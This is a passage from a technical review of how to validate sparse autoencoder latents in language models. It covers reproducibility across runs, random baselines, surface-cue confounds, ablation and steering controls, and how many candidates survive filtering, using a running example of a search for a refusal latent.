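Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the latents with the largest effect on the model were less reproducible than other latents. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each latent to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

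The cause is a small number of tokens, often the first in a text, with enormous activations. In the middle layers of the models tested, these outliers put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A TopK SAE can reproduce that direction with many different sets of latents, and different runs learn different sets. For example, one latent pointing along $(1, 0)$ can reproduce an activation of $(100, 0)$, but so can two latents pointing along $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, each with an activation of 100, because their second components cancel.

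Removing one latent of the pair leaves the other's second component uncancelled. The large error that results makes the latent look important.

TopK does not penalise large activations, so it does not favour the single latent over the pair. Adding a penalty on total activation favours the single latent, because the pair needs a total of 200 instead of 100. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

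They also trained SAEs on activations with the dominant direction removed, then added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the top-50 share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, it worked nearly as well to drop from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction was at least 0.01, which removed less than 4% of live latents. The two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounted for less of the variance, did not have the problem.

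A contrastive search does not rank latents by how much damage removing them does, but it could still pick up the same latents if it uses raw activation differences and includes the first token. The correction also affects only the top of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, 44 to 68% of latents still had a match after Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction.

### Filtered candidates in four dictionaries

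The studies above test a dictionary's latents in general, most of which nobody had picked out as candidates. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* tests candidates that had already passed a series of filters. The model estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. The researchers trained four SAEs of 1,024 latents from different random starts and repeated the search in each. They matched latents by role instead of decoder direction, so a role counted as replicated if some latent in the new dictionary passed the same tests.

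In three of the four dictionaries, a latent that responds to bright, clean events passed every control. In the fourth, the closest counterpart separated the events well on held-out data, with an AUROC of 0.874. With events matched on possible confounds, its lowest AUROC was 0.740, compared with at least 0.78 in the other three.

Another role was responding to events dominated by "auxiliary" pulses, which are more likely to be noise. Only the reference dictionary had a latent for this role that passed every control. Two other dictionaries had weaker versions, and one had no distinct candidate.

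Searching only the reference dictionary would not have revealed this. In that dictionary, the auxiliary latent's lowest AUROC after matching was 0.854, compared with 0.787 for the clean-event latent, although the researchers could not apply some of the controls to the auxiliary latent. All four dictionaries contained more than 100 latents whose average activation rose steadily with the share of auxiliary pulses. The model evidently represents the property, but SAE training does not reliably concentrate it in one latent.

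A latent that recurred across dictionaries was not necessarily meaningful either. Each dictionary contained a frequently active latent whose average activation rose with event brightness. Yet in the reference dictionary, this latent separated bright from dim events with an AUROC of only 0.53, barely better than chance (0.5).

### Untrained models

Researchers can also compare a candidate with what a search finds in an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the latents still received plausible automatic labels. This can happen because even an untrained network gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find latents for particular words.

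When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2, many labels again scored highly, but the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of matching thresholds. Comparing runs therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which the label scores did not do.

In the refusal search, the researcher can run the same prompts through an untrained copy of the model, train an SAE on its activations and repeat the search with the original labels. An untrained model cannot refuse, so any survivors must come from chance or from differences in the text. If this search also returns about 12 survivors, the original 12 are weak evidence that the trained model has a refusal latent.

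### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another the encoder directions. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

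These baselines did almost as well as fully trained SAEs on standard tests. They scored 0.87 on interpretability (fully trained SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 on detecting concepts with a few latents (0.72), and 0.73 on making targeted changes to the model's output (0.72). The interpretability comparison used a single run.

These results arguably reveal a weakness in the tests rather than in the latents. An interpretability score of 0.90 is poor evidence if a largely random SAE gets 0.87, but the similar scores don't show that the trained latents are random. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

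The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because its latents can still learn a good deal. A latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that direction. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 to that feature.

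Comparing runs would still expose it. If two runs pull different random starting points as far as allowed towards the same feature, the resulting directions have a similarity of only about $0.6^2 = 0.36$, well below the matching threshold.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran an experiment that the reply does not cover, in which they compared latents directly with known features. They simulated activations from 3,200 features, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three, including JumpReLU, recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The latents themselves were wrong in this experiment, although the result depends on the data, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

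JumpReLU's poor result also shows that stability is a limited criterion, because different SAEs can learn the same wrong latents. JumpReLU's latents were more reproducible than TopK's in GPT-2, but it recovered far fewer true features in this simulation.

### When only one dictionary exists

Researchers often work with a single public dictionary, but training another may take less compute than they expect. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE of 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. The second SAE can be informative even if it is not as good as the public one, but if it is much narrower or less thoroughly trained, failing to find the latent in it is weak evidence against the latent.

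Other dictionaries from the same release can show the effect of width or sparsity, but they may not be independent. Google's Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Agreement between these SAEs could therefore overstate how likely a latent is to reappear in one trained from a different seed.

If no second dictionary is available, the researcher can calculate the six statistics that Lim and colleagues' classifier uses. The classifier, trained on Pythia 70M, worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 its AUROC was 0.414, worse than chance, but rose to 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model. Nobody has tested it on other SAE types, so it is better suited to deciding which candidates to examine first than to rejecting any.

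The gain is modest even under good conditions. Suppose 76% of candidates are stable, as among the clear cases in Pythia 70M, and the classifier's scores follow normal curves. A cutoff that keeps 90% of the stable candidates would also keep about 38% of the unstable ones, raising the stable share from 76% to 88%.

To correct for massive activations, the researcher needs only the existing dictionary and a sample of the model's activations. The researcher finds the direction of greatest variance in the sample and sets aside any remaining candidate whose decoder direction aligns with it. A label about word fragments or initial letters is another reason for caution, because such labels are common among unstable latents.

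Looking for the behaviour without an SAE also helps. The neutrino researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation and does not depend on a random start. A single component separated both clean and auxiliary-dominated events from the rest, with an AUROC of about 0.85 for each. For refusal, the researcher could train a linear classifier on the raw activations and test it on new families of prompts. Success would show that the information does not depend on the dictionary, but not that it is stored in one place in the model.

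Without a second dictionary, the researcher should describe a survivor as a latent of that particular SAE. Another run could undermine the claim that the latent corresponds to a feature of the model, but it wouldn't change the fact that the latent fires more on refused requests.

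## Test survivors for surface cues and causal effect

A latent that reappears in every dictionary can still respond to the wrong thing. If every refused request in the invented search mentions a weapon, a latent for the word "weapon" will pass all the earlier filters. The researcher can catch this by changing the text and checking whether the latent's activation depends on the word or the refusal. They can also change the activation directly and check whether the model's refusals change.

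### Separate the cue from the behaviour

The original pairs compare refused requests that mention a weapon with answered requests that don't. The researcher also needs answered requests that mention a weapon, such as a question about weapons in a museum, and refused requests on other subjects. The table gives the average activation of three invented latents.

| Latent | Refused, mentions a weapon | Refused, no weapon | Answered, mentions a weapon | Answered, no weapon |
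|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three latents do well in the original comparison, which uses only the first and last columns. Latent A activates on the word and latent B on the refusal. Latent C activates only when both are present, so it may detect requests to make weapons.

Inserting a word can change both the latent's activation and the model's response, so the researcher should check that the model still answers the edited request. Inserting an unrelated word in the same place is a useful control, because almost any edit changes the activations of some latents.

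The cue may also be a language, a format or a position. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a latent in Gemma-2-9B that identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The latent did not fire on the French phrase, so it detected the English words rather than the concept. Another latent separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but fired mainly on punctuation. In that data set, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a period and the human texts in a space.

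### Why sparsity favours stable cues

In the simplified model that Ma and colleagues use to explain latents like these, the activation on a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "Wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. They assume that $g$ is random and spread evenly over $m$ other directions, so its typical size along any one of them is only $b/\sqrt{m}$ after scaling by $b$.

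The sparsity penalty lowers the reading along each direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue loses a little and survives. The expected share of the variation's squared size that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}.$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The cue then shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The variation keeps about 42% of its squared size if it is spread over 4 directions, but only about 0.2% if it is spread over 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK encoders.

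The argument favors the SAE by assuming that it has a perfect latent for every direction. But it also assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If reasoning had one, the penalty would preserve it as easily as the cue. The theory therefore explains how a search could return only cues, but experiments are needed to test whether this happens in practice.

### Inserting the cue into other text

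Ma and colleagues ran those experiments in 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. The reasoning texts were worked mathematics problems or step-by-step answers to general questions, and the team compared them with ordinary web text. The team tested the 100 top-ranked latents in each configuration.

For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it fired most strongly and inserted a few into the web text. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting them along with the words that usually come before them. They then measured how far the latent's activation rose above its level on the unaltered text.

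The main results cover 14 configurations on two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Together they include 1,400 candidates, counting a latent twice if it made the list for both sets of texts.

| Largest effect of the inserted tokens (Cohen's $d$) | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 614 | 44% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 18% |
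| Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that between 45 and 90% of candidate latents responded to the inserted tokens, depending on the configuration. That range includes effects as small as 0.2. They also classified each latent by its strongest response to any insertion method, which makes it more likely to count as responding. The 44% with large effects most clearly follow a word or phrase.

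### Writing counterexamples

The other 26% could have been responding to reasoning itself, or to a pattern too complex for a few inserted tokens to reproduce. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these latents per configuration, 248 in all, with the help of the language model Gemini 3 Pro:

1. Gemini read the texts and tokens that activated the latent most and proposed a pattern that the latent might detect.
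2. It wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. This counted against the latent if its activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
3. It paraphrased the reasoning texts that had activated the latent most, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. This counted against the latent if its activation stayed below 5% of the maximum.
4. It repeated these steps up to ten times, or until it had three counterexamples of each kind, and then gave a verdict.

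None of the 248 latents passed. Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as confounds. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases typical of textbook problems, such as "We are given".

The result is strong evidence against the label "reasoning latent" for these candidates, but the test is very hard to pass because even a good latent misses some suitable texts. Tian and colleagues found an average sensitivity of about 0.93 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents. At that rate, 43 paraphrases would contain three misses on average, and an adversary that looks for misses would need fewer paraphrases to find three. Running the same procedure on latents for an undisputed feature, such as Python code, would show how often it rejects a good latent.

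The candidates also came from a comparison between reasoning text and web text, which differ in subject and style as well as in reasoning. A search with closely matched pairs might have returned better candidates. The experiments concern text the model reads, not problems it is solving. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out latents that mix cues with aspects of reasoning, or reasoning that the model represents across many latents.

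### Ablation and steering

Tests on text reveal what activates a latent. To find out what the latent does, the researcher has to change the activations while the model runs. In symbols, ablation (at every token position) and steering by an amount $c$ are

$$x' = x - z_j d_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x + c\,d_j.$$

Both formulas edit the original activation and leave the rest of it unchanged. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one latent, would also introduce the reconstruction error, which can change the model's behaviour by itself. Some researchers set $z_j$ to its average instead of zero, which keeps the edited activation closer to what the model normally produces.

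Any large enough edit will change the output, so the effect of steering a latent means little without a comparison. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its top three latents at twice the latent's maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two drops are large, though the paper describes the changes as minimal or harmful. Those two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering may have stopped the model from giving usable answers. Steering with random latents at the same strength would have tested this.

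For ablation, suitable controls are random latents that fire about as often as the candidate on the same prompts and contribute vectors of about the same length. A control that never fires on those prompts, or contributes much less, makes the candidate look special because removing the control has little or no effect. For steering, suitable controls are the decoder directions of other latents, scaled to the same length as the candidate's edit.

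The candidate's rank among the controls gives a p-value by the same formula used for shuffled labels. If ablating a refusal latent reduces refusals more than ablating any of 99 controls, the p-value is 1/100. With 12 survivors, the corrected threshold is about 0.004, so meeting it requires at least 239 controls.

Two further checks are easy to run on a latent thought to promote refusal. First, ablating the latent should reduce refusals without damaging the model's answers to other requests. Second, adding its direction should increase refusals, and removing the direction should reduce them. The Qwen latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer" failed the second check.

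### When ablation changes nothing

Suppose a model refuses whenever the total push towards refusal is at least 3, and three latents each contribute 2. Ablating one leaves 4, so the model still refuses. Each latent therefore seems irrelevant when tested alone, although ablating any two would stop the refusal. Feature splitting makes such redundancy likely in a wide dictionary.

Counting refusals misses the effect of a single ablation here, because the total falls from 6 to 4 without crossing the threshold. The log-probability of a refusal would probably show the effect. The researcher can also ablate a group of similar latents and compare the result with ablating random groups matched for size, firing frequency and total contribution.

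Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report a null result that may have this explanation. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model had to supply the second person's name. It failed on 61. The latent most strongly associated with failure, out of 24,576, had a Cohen's $d$ of 2.93 and a label about cryptographic keys. This latent fired almost exclusively when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that object and on only 19 of the other 255.

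The sentences were otherwise built from the same templates with randomly chosen names and objects, so the word "keys" almost certainly causes failures. Ablating the latent, a plausible mechanism for this effect, did not reduce the failures. The model gave 2 correct answers out of 45 with the latent ablated and 3 without the ablation.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the damage may happen in an earlier layer, that the latent may be only a by-product of reading the word, or that several latents may share the effect. They don't choose between these explanations, but their other results make the last one plausible. The next nine latents in the ranking had almost equally large effect sizes, between 2.66 and 2.90, and a different latent ranked first for each of the four other random seeds used to generate new sentences. If many latents respond to "keys", ablating one leaves the others in place.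 Ablating them together would test whether they share the effect.

A search can also miss members of such a group, because related latents may have very different scores. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared the usual top 100 latents for steering with 32 sets that kept the top 50 and drew the rest at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered the model better than the top 100.

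The proposed remedy is to combine high-scoring latents with others that have similar decoder directions. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, selection method and task, but only by 1.4 percentage points on average. The improvement is also limited evidence about what the model normally uses, because steering depends only on the decoder direction. Two latents with similar directions will steer the model similarly even if they fire on different text.

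### How well activation scores predict effects

Guo and colleagues tested whether the latents with the highest scores have the most influence on the behaviour, as researchers often assume. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each. Their 11 tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic, and they measured the log-probability of the right answer.

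For each latent, they calculated the effect implied by a linear probe, which here is a regression of the output on the activation along the latent's decoder direction at the last token. They compared it with a prediction from the gradient, which describes how the output responds to a very small change in each activation. If $H$ stands for the activations, $F(H)$ for the output and $\Delta(H)$ for the edit, the predicted effect is

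$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\right].$$

One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every latent. Finally, the researchers steered with the latents or ablated them and measured the actual effects.

| Model | Gradient prediction as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Ablations whose sign the gradient predicts | Ablations whose sign the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
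| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The effects of small steering steps matched the gradient almost exactly. For latents chosen by the size of their probe coefficients, the coefficient was typically more than 100 times the actual steering effect.

The probe's accuracy at predicting the sign of an effect looks worse than chance because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no effect from ablating a latent that fires only earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a real effect that the probe missed, almost always for this reason. Probes that averaged over all positions fixed most of these cases but still overstated the effects overall.

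Latents that fire together cause another error. Suppose latents A and B always have the same activation, but later layers use only B. Across natural prompts, the output rises with A exactly as it does with B, so a probe on A implies the same effect, even though ablating A does not change the output. A correlation, a difference in means or a bootstrap interval would lead to the same error, because none can distinguish the two latents.

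The choice of score also changes which latent a researcher would pick. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each score's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest actual steering effect at its maximum activation. This was true of the gradient in 16 cases, the importance score used to select the candidates in three, and the probe coefficient in one.

The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because it estimates the effect being measured, but it becomes unreliable for strong edits. At five times the maximum activation, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most latents. A large effect shows only that the output is sensitive to a direction, not that the latent represents the behaviour in its label. The gradient of the log-probability of a typical refusal would be a quick way to decide which of the 12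 refusal survivors to ablate first.

### Compare with a probe on the raw activations

Researchers can also use the linear classifier on raw activations, suggested earlier for those without a second dictionary, to measure how much of a layer's information a latent leaves out. They compare how well the classifier and the latent separate the two conditions on new prompts.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi made this comparison for GPT-2's failures. The top latent alone had an AUROC of 0.839, the top 100 latents together had 0.927, and the raw residual stream had 0.929. The first figure is almost entirely due to the word "keys". The latent fired on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, and a detector that gave only a yes or no on those sentences would score

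$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{42}{61} - \frac{3}{239}\right) \approx 0.838.$$

The raw probe must have used information about the other failures too.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on Gemma-2-9B, using 113 data sets. To build the SAE probes, they ranked latents by the absolute difference in average activation, as a contrastive search does, and trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. For each data set, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first with the SAE probes included and then without them.

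With plenty of training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and average performance on new examples fell slightly when SAE probes were available. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight data sets with altered test examples, such as the French translations, they often did worse than the raw classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that classification is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a dictionary of the model's true features might not do much better than an ordinary probe.

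If a raw probe does better than a latent, the layer contains information about the behaviour that the latent lacks. The raw probe is then the better choice for a monitor that only has to detect refusals. The latent isn't necessarily spurious, because it may accurately represent one part of refusal, while the probe can combine hundreds of dimensions.

The raw probe may also rely on surface cues. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied their raw probe for ChatGPT's writing to 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation. A raw probe can also learn mistakes in the labels. In a data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Measured against the corrected labels, a single latent, a probe on 128 latents and the raw probe were about equally accurate overall, but on the mislabelled sentences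 the single latent was the most accurate and the raw probe the least.

The probe is most informative when the researcher trains it on equal numbers of all four combinations of refusal and cue, then tests it on new families. With this balance, the word "weapon" doesn't help distinguish refused requests from answered ones. If the probe succeeds where a latent like A fails, the layer distinguishes refusal from the word, and the search has returned the wrong latent. If the probe also fails, a linear classifier may not be able to read refusal from that layer and token position, and the researcher should try other layers and positions before searching the dictionary again.

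## How many candidates survive

In published searches, anywhere from none to all of the shortlisted latents survive. Much of this variation comes from the rules the researchers chose. A test keeps every latent that meets a fixed standard, so it can keep all of them or none. A quota, such as "keep the top 300", sets the number in advance.

### The multiple-choice audit

The most detailed published count comes from Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who looked for latents linked to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. They searched eight SAEs, four with about 16,000 latents each and four with about 65,000, for a total of roughly 328,000. Their main search used the four token positions that can be found without the answer key, and a separate search used the two positions that can only be found with it.

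| Step | Kind of rule | Left in the main search | Left in the answer-key search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up to 100 latents per probe | Quota | 81,304 | 48,888 |
| Apply five eligibility rules | Four fixed thresholds and a percentile cutoff | 2,205 | 1,100 |
| Keep the latents with the most evidence | Quota | 300 | 300 |
| Check the direct effect on the answer | Thresholds, percentile cutoffs and caps | 55 | 22 |

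The probes in the first step are linear models trained on the latents' activations, with six probes for each combination of data set, SAE, response format and token position. Four separated groups of answers, such as wrong from right. The other two predicted how uncertain the model was and how far the correct answer led the strongest wrong one. The main search involved more than 4,000 probes, so it is not surprising that a quarter of all the latents entered the ranking.

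A latent ranked $r$th by a probe earned $Q/\log_2(r+1)$ points, where $Q$ measures how well the probe did on validation data. With a $Q$ of 0.5, the top latent earned 0.5 points and the hundredth earned 0.075. A latent's final score was the sum of its points minus penalties, such as one for firing on too many prompts.

The audit does not estimate how many latents would reach each step by chance. If someone shuffled which answers were wrong, about half of the probes that separate groups would still do slightly better than chance on the validation data, and their latents would earn points. The top 300 would probably fill up again, though with much lower scores.

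### The eligibility rules

Four of the five rules were described earlier: a minimum and a maximum level of activity, evidence from at least two data sets, and a sign consistency of at least 0.60. The consistency rule is weak for latents with little evidence. Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculated consistency within each token position, then averaged, so a latent with one piece of evidence per position automatically gets a perfect score.

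The fifth rule, the artefact check, sets an 80% limit on a latent's dependence on the answer letter, the template, the answer order or the text. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured dependence on letter, template and order by comparing versions of the same question. They measured dependence on the text by the latent's strongest link to properties such as length, subject or the similarity of the options. A latent had to pass in every setting that contributed evidence for it.

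If the four ranks were unrelated, about 41% of latents would pass in one setting, but only 17% in two and 3% in four. The rule is therefore more likely to remove latents that predict errors in many settings, which are the ones a researcher would most like to keep. The ranks are probably related in practice, which would make this effect smaller. The audit doesn't report how many latents each rule removed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

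The rule can also remove a real cause. A medical latent may be part of the reason a model often fails on medical questions, but the rule treats the latent's link to the subject as an artefact.

### From 300 latents to 55

The last step estimates how strongly each latent pushes the model towards the correct answer:

$$C = A\, d^{\top}(u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Here $A$ is the latent's activation, $d$ is its decoder direction, and each $u$ is the direction that the model's output layer uses to score an answer letter. A latent with an activation of 20 and an alignment of 0.05 has a $C$ of 1. The estimate excludes the latent's effects through later layers.

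A latent could qualify if its largest effect in one direction was at least 1, its average effect in that direction exceeded 0.02, and the direction agreed across at least 75% of settings. It also had to rank in the top 5% in at least one setting. Latents with large effects in mixed directions could qualify too. Nourbakhsh and colleagues capped the number from each SAE at five per category and 25 overall, so the totals of 55 and 22 partly reflect these caps. Of the 55, 26 still had a label flagging a possible artefact or a particular topic.

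### What the interventions found

The researchers edited one latent at a time on up to ten test prompts per setting, the ones where it was most active. They set the latent to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they made the same edits to random active latents.

Editing the selected latents in the question or options changed the correct answer's lead by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random latents. At the final prompt token, the selected latents had a smaller effect than random ones (0.154 against 0.237). After an adjustment for edit size and other differences, the selected latents had a clearly larger effect than random ones only in the options.

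Edits to the question or options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers with the selected latents and 0.058% with random ones. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, but this threefold advantage depends on counting each of the five edits separately. Several edits often corrected the same answer, so the 35 corrections with selected latents came from only 14 combinations of a latent and a prompt, while the eight with random latents came from eight. When each combination is counted once, the selected latents corrected about 0.38% of wrong answers and the random ones 0.29%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

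The same edits to selected latents also turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones, so they did as much harm as good. In the answer-key search, edits corrected six answers and made 14 correct ones wrong. The figures of 55 and 22 therefore count the latents that were tested, and the experiment did not confirm that editing any of them dependably corrects errors.

### Why 679 of 711 latents failed the artefact check

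HalluSAE, the rival method, selected 711 latents. Of these, 679 (95.5%) exceeded the 80% limit in every setting where it selected them, 23 exceeded it in only some of those settings, and nine never did.

The density of these latents makes a high artefact score more likely. Suppose a latent is either on or off, and the prompts that activate it differ from the rest in length by $\delta$ standard deviations. If it fires on a share $p$ of prompts, its correlation with length is

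$$\delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

With a $\delta$ of 1, that is 0.49 for a latent active on 58% of prompts (the median for HalluSAE) and 0.04 for one active on 0.13% (the median for the audit's own selection). The percentile ranks compare latents directly, so the denser one looks much more contaminated even though the difference in length is the same. The HalluSAE latents may well track formatting, as dense latents often do, but the 95.5% figure partly reflects their density.

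HalluSAE's latents also predicted errors only slightly better than random latents (AUROC 0.775 vs. 0.761). Editing HalluSAE's latents changed the correct answer's lead by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much as editing the audit's own latents at the same position, but it did not correct detectably more answers.

### A causal filter that removed nothing

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, studied how strongly they had to steer with a latent before a model refused more requests. They ranked latents by how much more often they fired on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. They then fixed each latent at a reference strength and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities:

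$$\delta = \sum_{\text{tokens}} \left|p_{\text{steered}} - p_{\text{base}}\right|.$$

They discarded latents with a $\delta$ below 0.01. The largest possible value is 2, and a change of 0.01 means only half a percentage point of probability moved from some tokens to others, which almost any strong edit could cause.

In Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 latents passed at both layers tested. In Qwen3-8B, 113 remained. One Gemma 2 condition ended with 75 latents and the other five with exactly 100 each. The repeated count of 100 suggests an additional quota, although the study describes only the threshold. Without the same measurement for random latents, a pass rate of 100% could mean that every latent was relevant or that the threshold was too low to exclude anything.

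A quota that is too large can also admit latents without positive scores. In the condition with 75 latents, 59 never fired on the 99 safety-related prompts that the researchers used for selection. If both steps read activations in the same way, these 59 scored zero or less in the ranking and entered the top 300 only because too few latents had positive scores.

Steering with 73 of the 75 latents still raised the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points in that condition, so at least 57 of the 59 inactive latents had this effect. Adding a latent's direction can therefore make a model refuse even if the latent is never active when the model reads similar requests without steering.

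### The counts side by side

The table includes counts from earlier sections. A dash means that no estimate of chance survivors is available.

| Study | Latents searched | Filters | Left at the end | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues, main search | 328,000 in eight SAEs | Two quotas, eligibility rules, direct effect | 55 | — |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues, with answer key | The same 328,000 | The same | 22 | — |
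| Khan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | Top 300, then change in output | 75 | — |
| Khan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | The same | 300 at each layer | — |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.1 million | Top 1,000, then top 10 by steering | 10 | — |
| Hoang and colleagues | About 65,000 per SAE | Active on 90% of examples and across families | 4 to 78 per task | — |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 24,576 | Correction for multiple tests | 146 | 5% risk of any |
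| Carlson | 12,005 live | Limit on five or more false hits | 11 | About 1.2 |
| *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* | 512 of 32,768 | Knockoffs | 129 | About 13 |
| Khera | 89 candidates | Ablation with e-values | 6 | At most 0.3 |
| *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | 405 testable candidates | Ablation | About 180 | About 2 |
| Ma and colleagues | 248 candidates | Counterexamples | 0 | — |
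| Lim and colleagues | 8,192, of which 97% live | Match in two other runs | About 5,300 | — |

In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues used two quotas to set how many latents they kept. Their search would have returned 10 latents whether 10 or 500 of the candidates influenced the behaviour. Their evidence is the steering effect of each latent, not the number returned.

A low expected count does not rule out confounds either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the Holm correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, and 146 latents passed. When they removed the 45 prompts that mention "the keys", only five passed.

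We found no published search that combines support, bootstrap, direction-consistency and leave-one-out filters. The closest is *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, which requires a minimum response rate and consistent signs, then repeats the selection with one method of altering prompts left out. It does not filter latents by how often they are selected in bootstrap samples. Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals in a separate analysis but did not use them to decide which latents were eligible.

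### Why survival rates are not comparable

The survival rate depends on which set of latents is used as the denominator. The 55 latents in the multiple-choice audit are 0.02% of the latents in the eight SAEs, 0.07% of those ranked, 2.5% of those eligible and 18% of those shortlisted. Reporting only the last figure makes the search look far more successful than reporting the first.

Counts can also include duplicates. In the audit, a latent in a narrow dictionary and its near-duplicate in a wider one count as two. The study by Ma and colleagues has also appeared under the title *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), so a reader collecting counts should include it only once.

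Even an identical test can give very different rates. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched latents between SAEs trained on the same image model from different random starts. It then tested whether removing either latent in a pair had a similar effect on the model's output. In each of three settings, it tested 2,560 pairs:

| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed |
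|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

The rates differ because the models, layers and widths differ. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, since fresh images gave almost the same counts. The test was also reliable. It passed all 640 pairs made from rescaled copies of an SAE, as it should, and rejected all 640 pairs made from shuffled copies.

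Survival rates could also differ between studies that use the same filters but different numbers of prompts. More prompts make it easier for a latent to reach a minimum support but harder for it to have perfectly consistent signs, so the survival rate could rise or fall.

### When nothing survives

An empty list could mean that no latent tracks the behaviour, or that the search had too little data to find one. To tell the difference, the researcher can plant an effect of known size and measure how often the filters recover it:

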